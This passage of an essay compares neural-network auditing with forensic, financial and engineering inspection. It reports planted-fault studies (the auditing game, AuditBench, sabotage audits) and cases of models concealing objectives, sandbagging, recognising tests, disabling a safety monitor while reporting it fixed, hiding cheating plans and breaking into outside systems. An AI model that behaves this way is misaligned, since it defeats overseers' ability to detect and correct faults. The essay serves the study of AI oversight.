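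Fingerprint searches also performed poorly in blind tests. In these searches, an examiner submits a print from a crime scene to a database, and software returns a list of candidates for her to compare. Gardner and Neuman (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, found that when the right person was in the database, the list included that person only 41.7% of the time. The prints were of mixed quality. They averaged 53 on a 100-point scale, and the researchers counted only scores above 65 as good, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025). Suppose a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that a burglar's prints are on file. A search that finds no match should lower that only to about 37%, even if the examiner never overlooks the right candidate.

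The laboratory also tried hiding the first firearms examiner's conclusions from the second, who normally sees them. The examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 checks. In the mock cases, where most second examiners could see the first answer, Neuman and colleagues record only one disagreement from 2018 to mid-2021. The two sets contained different cases, but the contrast suggests that a second examiner adds less when they know the first answer.

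Houston's programme mainly measures how well the laboratory works. It has led to some fixes, but nobody has compared the laboratory's error rate with that of a similar laboratory that doesn't use mock cases.

### Credit ratings after the crisis

There is some evidence that payment affects credit ratings too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

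The American reforms after 2008 still let issuers pay the agencies that rated them. An agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay upfront. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated, and exposed agencies to more lawsuits. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, three finance researchers, compared company bond ratings before and after the act and in 2015 reported no evidence that they had become more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not go on to default, and investors learned less from their downgrades. These effects were stronger in industries where Moody's and S&P had less competition from Fitch and, the researchers argued, more reason to protect their reputations.

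An agency that fears blame for missing a default can protect itself by rating every borrower lower, without learning more about any of them. The study doesn't settle whether the reforms failed. The act applied to all the large agencies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the economy was recovering over the same period. The study also covers company bonds, not the mortgage securities that caused most of the trouble.

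### Which remedy for which weakness?

Paying an inspector from a central fund helps when she can see a fault but would lose money by reporting it, but it doesn't by itself help her see more. Assigning inspectors at random stops the inspected party from choosing a lenient one, though the party may still control what she sees. In Gujarat, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for that day. Unannounced checks and disguised test cases address this problem.

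An inspection of unknown sensitivity needs to be tested on cases with known answers. Houston's mock cases provide such a test, as do the planted bugs in mutation testing and the fake guns in airport X-ray images. Gujarat's repeat measurements are a weaker version. The engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same technology, so they could expose an invented figure but not a pollutant that none of the standard tests detects.

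Measuring a method's sensitivity, even well, does not improve the method. In Houston's mock cases, examiners ruled out a match between two bullets only when the guns differed in design, such as in the number of barrel grooves. When the guns shared a design, no examiner could tell the bullets apart with confidence, and more mock cases would only measure that limit more precisely. The laboratory has begun to explore 3D imaging, which may show marks that its microscopes do not.

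## How often does neural network inspection find planted faults?

Researchers have begun to test neural network inspection much as the Houston laboratory tests its analysts. Someone trains a network to have a fault, and an inspector who doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it. In tests of language models since 2025, success rates have ranged from under 3% to 100%, though the 100% came from only three faulty models.

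### Weights, activations and outputs

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic and produces more text. The weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. The version of Llama used in several of these tests has 70 billion of them. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes for a particular input. Researchers call an inspection "black-box" if it uses only the outputs, and "white-box" if it also uses the weights or activations.

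A developer can print out every activation, but a single one rarely corresponds to an idea that a person would recognise. Researchers can get something more readable with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. To build a probe for lying, a researcher collects activations from honest and dishonest answers and fits a rule that separates them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes on models they had trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. The probes scored above 0.99, almost perfect, on the index that the polygraph committee used. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and it can succeed even if the network never uses the information that the probe picks up.

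A researcher can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming a fault first. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation pattern as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and to rebuild the pattern from them. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the labels can be wrong. The rebuilt pattern is also never exact, so a fault could be in the part that the SAE leaves out. When OpenAI put rebuilt activations into GPT-4 in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

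### Neuron coverage

An earlier approach adapted coverage figures from software testing. A single input runs almost every line of a neural network's program, so line coverage is close to useless. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, the network's basic computing units, instead of lines. A neuron was covered if at least one test input raised its activation above a threshold. Other researchers soon suggested finer versions, such as dividing each neuron's activation range into bands and counting how many the tests reached.

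Neuron coverage had the same weakness as statement coverage, because an active neuron doesn't show that the network gave the right answer. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and the number of errors it exposed. They suspected that earlier successes came from searching for inputs designed to fool the network, which finds errors regardless of coverage. A year later, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing coverage led to test suites that exposed fewer defects and had less natural-looking inputs.

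Some researchers then measured how much an input's activations differed from those seen in training, or first tested the inputs on which the network was least certain. These methods help a tester choose inputs, but measuring how many of a network's faults an inspection would find requires planted faults.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judges by scoring answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained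 to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. Only three teams had a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

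The successful teams all found the few documents that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model about reward models. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that the sentence activated until it found one that responded to those documents.

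The researchers later found the same documents just as easily without looking inside the model, by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence. The SAE was therefore not needed to find them, although it had first seemed to have extracted a secret from the model. The SAE did better than text search when the researchers started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes, while the active SAE features included some about reward model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

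The test contained only one fault, so three successes out of four do not establish a sensitivity of 75%. More teams would have allowed a more precise estimate of how easy this model was to diagnose, but would not have provided evidence about other faults. Even for this model, if the teams had been four independent attempts under the same conditions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. But the teams had different access, and that difference exactly matched which teams succeeded. The game also included no sound model, so it could not measure how often teams report a hidden objective where none exists. Anthropic itself advises against strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, partly because real training data may contain no small set of documents that explains the fault.

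Later work shows how much success depended on those documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the same game with a new white-box tool. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation pattern in ordinary English, and another learns to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Without access to the training data, an auditor found the hidden objective 12 to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when given other tools for reading the model's internals. The gain is proportionally large, but the auditor still missed the fault in at least 85% of attempts.

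The fault also became harder to find when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in a different model, Llama, for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. In the original game, one black-box technique had the model complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, and this revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of samples. On the new model the rate was close to zero. One SAE feature became active when the model exploited the supposed errors, but it also responded to chemistry terms in the original Llama. The researchers knew what they had planted when they found this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

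### AuditBench

A better estimate requires many planted faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama, each in four ways, to make 56 faulty models. One behaviour is to flatter every user. Others, such as praising everything Anthropic researchers write or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either demonstrations or descriptions of it. The demonstrations were 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The descriptions were 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way.

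Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, models in the first release that were trained on descriptions confessed in about 51% of held-out tests, and those trained on demonstrations in about 9%. The researchers therefore used an automated interrogator to extract confessions and another model to rewrite them as innocent answers. The milder form of concealment training used the rewritten answers as examples to follow. The stronger form also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and confession rates fell to 1 or 2%.

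The inspector was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to find the planted behaviour. It could chat with the faulty model and, in most versions of the test, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. The table gives some of the results.

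| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's part, set up in bulk | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model's answer must start with, written in bulk | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
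| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | White-box | 22.3% |

The white-box tools did worse overall than the best black-box ones. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on descriptions with mild concealment, the average success rate was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. For models trained on demonstrations with mild concealment, it was about 34% with or without them. With strong concealment, adding a white-box tool lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on average.

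The training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, trained on descriptions with mild concealment, and in 22.2% on the hardest, trained on demonstrations with strong concealment. The best tool, bulk text continuation, reached 86.6% on the easiest type. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. A developer who tested the tool only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate how much a clean result should reassure them about harder ones.

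As a rough guide, suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an inspection has a sensitivity equal to one of those averages and raises no false alarms. A clean result would lower the risk from 10% to about 5% for the type of fault that is easiest to find, and to about 8% for the hardest.

These success rates aren't strictly sensitivities, though. An agent that has to make ten guesses never reports that a model is clean, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false alarm rate. The agent's instructions also told it there was something to find. Like human screeners, an AI inspector may search less persistently if most of the models it sees are sound.

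The averages also combine behaviours with very different detection rates. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it identified a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16. Running the same agent again would therefore help less than one would expect from an average of 35.5%.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's raw results contained evidence of the behaviour, by giving the results to a classifier along with the answer. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap".

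In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for giving the model raw text to continue, the agent never used it. This explains much of the benefit of the helper model, which made up for it by generating up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

A tool could also send the agent in the wrong direction. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which wasn't among the planted behaviours. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. They still did better than agents with chat alone on some behaviours, catching models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17. They found the concern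 for animal welfare in only 37.

In other runs the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. The SAE produced closely related features, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. It is much easier to recognise such a feature as a clue if you already have the answer, as the classifier did.

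The SAE did help the agent find the bias against AI regulation. On the model where the agent had found that bias in only one run of 16, features about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy, and it found the bias in eight. With two of the black-box tools, however, it found the bias in 15 runs on the same model, so exposing this fault didn't require internal inspection.

The relevant sensitivity is that of the tool and its reader together, as with the pressure gauge on the Deepwater Horizon. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so an agent using one of the stronger models now available might close some of the gap.

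### Tests of a developer's own audit

Anthropic audits its models before release for signs of misalignment, meaning aims or habits that the developer doesn't want. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were benign. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

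The agent's summary report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined its notes on thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. Anyone who relied on the summary would have judged the other two saboteurs safe, but the researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

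Finding three faults out of three puts the 95% lower bound on sensitivity at only 37%, and that bound applies only to faults like these, from saboteurs with no training in concealment. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled its checks and reported that the monitor was fixed. Black-box methods have done worse against models that hide something. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which inspectors who could see only outputs failed to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests.

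Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and could not have undermined the assessment behind that claim. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity. METR pointed out that the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more.

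Internal inspection gives some support to METR's first concern. Anthropic used its tool for describing activations on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this in its answers. The figure was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary use by customers. Looking inside the model therefore weakened a clean result from its outputs. The descriptions can be false, though. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text, and a false claim about the model's suspicions would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

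Anthropic's headline conclusions still rely heavily on behaviour. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document released with the model, Anthropic calls the model roughly comparable to its predecessor Opus 4.8 "in tests of its behavior". Readers can also easily misread the scope of such tests. Three days after publishing a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic (2026) corrected it to explain that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

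### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Models develop some of the planted behaviours without anyone intending it. AuditBench includes two kinds of sycophancy, and when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. The objective in the auditing game was an extreme version of a known problem, in which a model learns to please whatever scores it instead of doing what people want. Models also commit sabotage that nobody planted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios.

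Planted faults are less like those from ordinary training in how they get into the network. Researchers usually plant a fault by taking a finished model and training it briefly on one thing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's internal activity, and they think a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be harder to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* provides related evidence, isolating a planted behaviour by comparing the weights before and after the additional training and keeping only the main direction of change. Ordinary training makes many changes at once, so an inspector may not have such a clean comparison.

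Inspectors of real models also have fewer hints. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, teams received pairs of similar networks and had to identify the one with a hidden harmful behaviour. With hints, one group of methods identified the faulty image network every time. Effective audits of language models also needed some hint about where the behaviour would appear.

Some planted faults may be harder to find than real ones, because researchers trained the models to hide them and nobody deliberately does that to a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues found an accidental fault in their own benchmark that was easy to see. Some of the data for the stronger concealment training contained the user's side of a conversation where the model's answer should have been, so the models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. A later scan found this in about 20% of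 11,060 records of the agent's investigations. The fault was visible in the outputs, but it was noticed only when someone looked for behaviours other than the planted ones. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

In a more serious case, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The scan left out a set of records that belonged in that group. Anthropic discovered the omission in August 2026, scanned those records too, and found a fourth incident from January.

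## Where does the comparison with neural networks fail?

In some ways a neural network is easier to inspect than a company, a patient or an oil well. Wirecard's auditors saw mostly what its managers gave them, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew had to use pressures and flows at the surface to judge cement more than three miles down. An inspector who works for a network's developer can read every weight and activation, but has difficulty working out what they mean.

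### Copying, rerunning and altering

A network inspector can also copy the network exactly. Munns and Schneider had to cut up their steel specimens to find out what flaws they contained, but the inspector can take a copy apart and still have the original. She can also ask one copy a question, ask a fresh copy with no memory of the first conversation, and compare the answers, which an auditor can't do with a finance director he suspects of lying.

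A researcher can run a neural network again on the same input with one part changed, whereas a doctor who removes a suspicious patch of tissue never learns whether it would have killed the patient. In the auditing game, researchers switched features on and off to confirm that those features caused the model to add chocolate.

Faults are also easier to plant in neural networks. AuditBench made 56 faulty models, which took computing time but harmed nobody. Welding engineers and crime laboratories can plant faults too, but they must make each one by hand. In medicine, nobody may give a patient a tumour to test a scanner.

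Ordinary software has all these advantages too. A programmer can copy a program, rerun it and plant thousands of bugs in it overnight. CrowdStrike's engineers could have done this, but they still released the update that crashed 8.5 million computers, because none of their tests made the program read the 21st field.

### Access and understanding

A programmer can also read source code that another person wrote to be read, but nobody wrote a network's weights. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording to show that complete access to a system's parts does not guarantee an understanding of how it works. Jonas and Kording applied the methods of brain research to a simulated chip from an early home computer. They knew every connection in the chip and could disable its transistors one at a time. The methods revealed many patterns but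 not how the chip processed information.

Finding information inside a network also doesn't show that the network will use it. Konrad and colleagues describe a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between hazard detection from a model's internal activity and hazard detection in its output. An inspector who saw only the internal signal might have expected far more warnings than the model gave.

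Outside inspectors often can't see the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of leading AI companies up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They had less access than a financial auditor, who sees the company's books.

Access has improved since then for a few organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks at the company and can use its internal tools. They can't see customers' data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the models' architecture, because METR may also work for Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share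 architectural details when the stakes justify it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### What counts as a fault?

A welding code specifies which imperfections the inspector must reject. People can still apply the wrong criteria, as they did in Sperko's polypropylene plant case, but they could have looked up the right ones. Nobody has written an equivalent code for neural networks.

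Some network faults have no clear boundary. A chatbot should be polite without flattering every user, but people disagree about where politeness ends. Asking users doesn't settle the question because, as Konrad and colleagues note, people sometimes prefer the flattering answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that had already reached the public. Whether a fault is acceptable also depends on how the model is used. A model that occasionally invents a fact may be acceptable for drafting emails but not for diagnosing patients, so the same inspection could justify approving it for one use and refusing it for the other.

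It is easier to agree about extreme harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. This definition identifies which outcomes an inspector should worry about, but it doesn't specify what to look for in the weights, whereas a welding code specifies how long a crack may be.

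Financial auditing lies somewhere in between. Auditors must use judgement to decide whether accounts are fair "in all material respects", but they have detailed standards and a long record of past disputes to guide them.

### No base rate and few confirmed outcomes

Radiologists know roughly how many women in 1,000 have breast cancer, because they have screened millions. Nobody knows what share of leading AI models have a hidden dangerous tendency. There are few leading models, they differ from one another, and no one has examined any of them thoroughly enough to serve as a reference. Two people who agree about an inspection's sensitivity can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same clean result, and no data would show who is right.

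Polygraph examiners have the same problem with spies. The committee that reviewed their work had to invent a figure to illustrate its argument.

Inspectors of networks also rarely find out whether they were right. Doctors who miss a cancer usually hear about it within a few years. If a developer sees a suspicious sign in a network and retrains it, nobody learns what the network would have done otherwise. If the developer sees nothing suspicious and no disaster follows, the network may have been sound, or it may have a fault that nothing has triggered yet. Airport screeners are in much the same position.

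Incident reports could supply some of the missing outcomes. Brundage and colleagues went through the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents to check that their list of risks covered them. Such a database can show what kinds of harm occur, but it can't give a miss rate unless someone also knows which of the systems had earlier passed an inspection for the same fault. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the Senate's version of the law, the state would publish anonymised totals every year from 2029, but these would still leave out the earlier inspections.

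### Did any assessment miss a 2026 incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An earlier assessment counts as a false negative only if it examined the same model in a similar setting for this kind of behaviour and reported nothing wrong, so the break-in alone does not show that earlier testers missed something.

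According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the usual outside tests could not have caught the fault. Evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved version of the network that the company is about to release, and the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. But if Apollo is right about the timing, the incident was outside the scope of those tests, and they no more missed it than a radiologist misses a cancer that starts after the scan. If someone had earlier checked the evaluation's own safeguards and declared them secure, it would be fairer to criticize that declaration.

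Two smaller cases are easier to count as false assurance. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about, and Anthropic's search for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems at first overlooked the January incident. The second was clearly a miss, but Anthropic was searching past conversations, so it is little evidence of how well anyone can inspect a network.

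### New versions and identical copies

A sound weld will probably still be sound next month, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer may change the weights, or keep them and change other parts of the system, for example by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter. The developer may also run several versions at once, so that an auditor approves the public product while employees use a riskier version with wider permissions.

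In computer security too, a system can change after it passes inspection. LiteLLM, for example, loosened a rule a month after its clean report. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a self-driving car could need more than twice its original test mileage after a software update. Aircraft engineers can time the next inspection by how fast a missed crack would grow, but nobody has a comparable way to predict how a fault in a neural network will develop from one version to the next. However, a developer can rerun an automated test on every version, while a hospital can't scan every patient each week.

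Networks also differ from valves and patients because every copy of a network has the same weights. In the earlier factory example, the inspector passed 910 valves and ten of them were faulty, a risk of 1.1% for each. If a company runs 910 copies of one network, and a clean inspection has left a 1.1% risk that the network is faulty, the expected number of faulty copies is still ten. But there is a 98.9% chance that none is faulty and a 1.1% chance that all 910 are, in which case they might all fail on the same day.

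Having identical copies also helps the inspector, because she needs to examine only one, and a repair to the weights can be installed in all of them. Shared faults also occur outside AI. Every computer that installed CrowdStrike's update received the same error, and the Boeing 787s all had batteries of the same design.

### Training on the inspection result

A developer that finds a fault will naturally try to remove it and inspect the network again. Suppose the developer trains 100 networks, and 50 have a serious fault. The inspection always detects the fault in 25 of those 50 and never in the other 25. If the developer discards the networks that fail the inspection, 75 remain, and a third of those are faulty.

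Now suppose it retrains the 25 that failed until they pass. If the retraining removed the fault, 25 of the 100 networks are still faulty. If it removed only the sign the inspector was looking for, 50 are still faulty, as many as before the inspection. The inspector sees 100 clean results in both cases.

There is evidence that the worse case can happen. In 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When they penalised it for such reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The AuditBench team did something similar on purpose in 2026 by training its models not to confess.

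Tumours and cracks in welds don't adapt to inspection, but people do. Wirecard's managers produced the documents that auditors asked for, bombers switched to shoe bombs and liquid explosives, and malware writers test their programs against antivirus software before releasing them. Fraud investigators would already be familiar with a subject that changes to suit the inspection.

With a network, however, inspection can mislead even if nobody intends any deception. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever scores well, and hiding the sign of a fault can score as well as removing the fault. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their tests in an environment that the developer can't observe. That would make it harder for the developer to train on those tests, even by accident, although it could still learn from a series of passes and failures.

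### Networks that recognise tests

In a 2025 study cited by Konrad and colleagues, Needham and others tested whether models can tell a record of a test from a record of ordinary use. On the index the polygraph committee used, where 0.5 is guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Anthropic's 2026 descriptions of Claude's internal activity likewise suggested that Claude sometimes suspected a test without writing this down.

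The 0.83 figure shows only that the model could sort the records when asked to, not that it behaves better when it recognises a test. But according to other research that Konrad and colleagues cite, models can be prompted or trained to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, so a clean result on such a test needs some evidence that the model was trying.

Some machines and many people can detect a test, unlike steel and tumours. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Analysts at the Houston crime laboratory spotted some of the mock cases, and the laboratory made its later ones more convincing. An inspector of neural networks can make her tests more convincing too. Unlike the laboratory, she can also copy the model, edit the copy's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it, and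 see whether its behaviour changes.

### Who chooses and pays the inspectors?

AI companies mostly choose their own outside inspectors. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody had settled how to fund them even after Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House endorsed the idea.

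In one respect, Anthropic's conditions for METR are stricter than those most financial auditors work under, because Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. It can remove only narrow kinds of information agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that regulators send the examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

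Inspectors also need staff who will talk to them. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 and said they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how strong a conclusion an audit of an AI company can support. The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates.

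| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What could still escape her | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system's outputs and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, or abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internal workings, records and staff interviews | Problems in areas she didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
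| 3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and all relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on the computing hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. They consider level 4 infeasible for now.

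The levels help describe an audit's scope and how far the auditor had to take the company's word, but they don't measure sensitivity. An auditor at level 3 can read every weight of a network without understanding them, and Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at that level. The higher levels mainly guard against a company that deceives its auditor, but a network that behaves differently during tests could mislead both the auditor and an honest company.

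Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of this kind. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their revenues exceed $500 million, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Senate's version let the developer choose and pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Those rules forbid a bonus for a clean report but don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year, which was the weakness of Gujarat's old system and of issuer-paid credit ratings.

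The auditor also judges whether the company has complied with the law, including its own published safety framework. A clean report will therefore be more like a payment-card certificate than a weld inspection. A company could follow every procedure in its framework and still release a network with a fault that none of them can detect.

Some critics doubt that anyone can do the audits of AI developers that Illinois has ordered. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Responding to such doubts, the bill's House sponsor said that both small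 specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits.

California has started by regulating the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029, though the governor has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year. These auditors may not assess their own earlier work. California doesn't require companies to have an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability if their AI does harm. A clean result would weaken liability as a safeguard, much as an AAA rating let banks hold less capital.

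### Four views of what inspection is for

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on inspecting a network's internals. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies these internals, once thought such work could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that people who rightly distrust tests of a model's outputs were overlooking equally deep problems with inspecting its internals. He regards internal inspection as one imperfect signal to combine with others.

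Most of the differences above don't undermine this view, because it is such a modest claim. Its weak point is that it relies on output tests and internal inspections being independent. An output test adds no reassurance if it misses the same faults as an internal inspection, and a developer that trains on the results of both makes this overlap more likely.

The internal signal may deserve more weight than the output tests. Companies train commercial models hard to sound friendly and honest, which may have reduced the value of their outputs as evidence more than that of their activations. Experiments on models with less of this training could then overstate how well output tests work on commercial models, although the AuditBench team did train its models to conceal their faults.

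Some people take a more demanding view, that most of the value of looking inside a network would come from a guarantee that the inspector had missed nothing. They argue that a method that finds only some faults is unreliable under any selection, even when engineers simply try one design after another until something passes. Suppose that of 100 possible designs, 90 have a fault the inspection detects, five have one it can't detect and five are sound. The inspection catches 90 of the 95 faulty designs, yet five of the ten that pass are faulty.

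That example assumes that nearly every design is bad. If 90 of the 100 were sound, five had a detectable fault and five had an undetectable one, about 5% of those that passed would be faulty, roughly half the original share. So partial inspection can be worth having even when developers use it to choose designs, but how much it helps depends on the share of designs that are faulty to begin with, which nobody knows. The number of designs that failed before one passed would be a clue. Weld inspectors, doctors and auditors have also never offered a guarantee. They manage without one because leak detectors, second appointments and other measures can limit the harm when they miss something.

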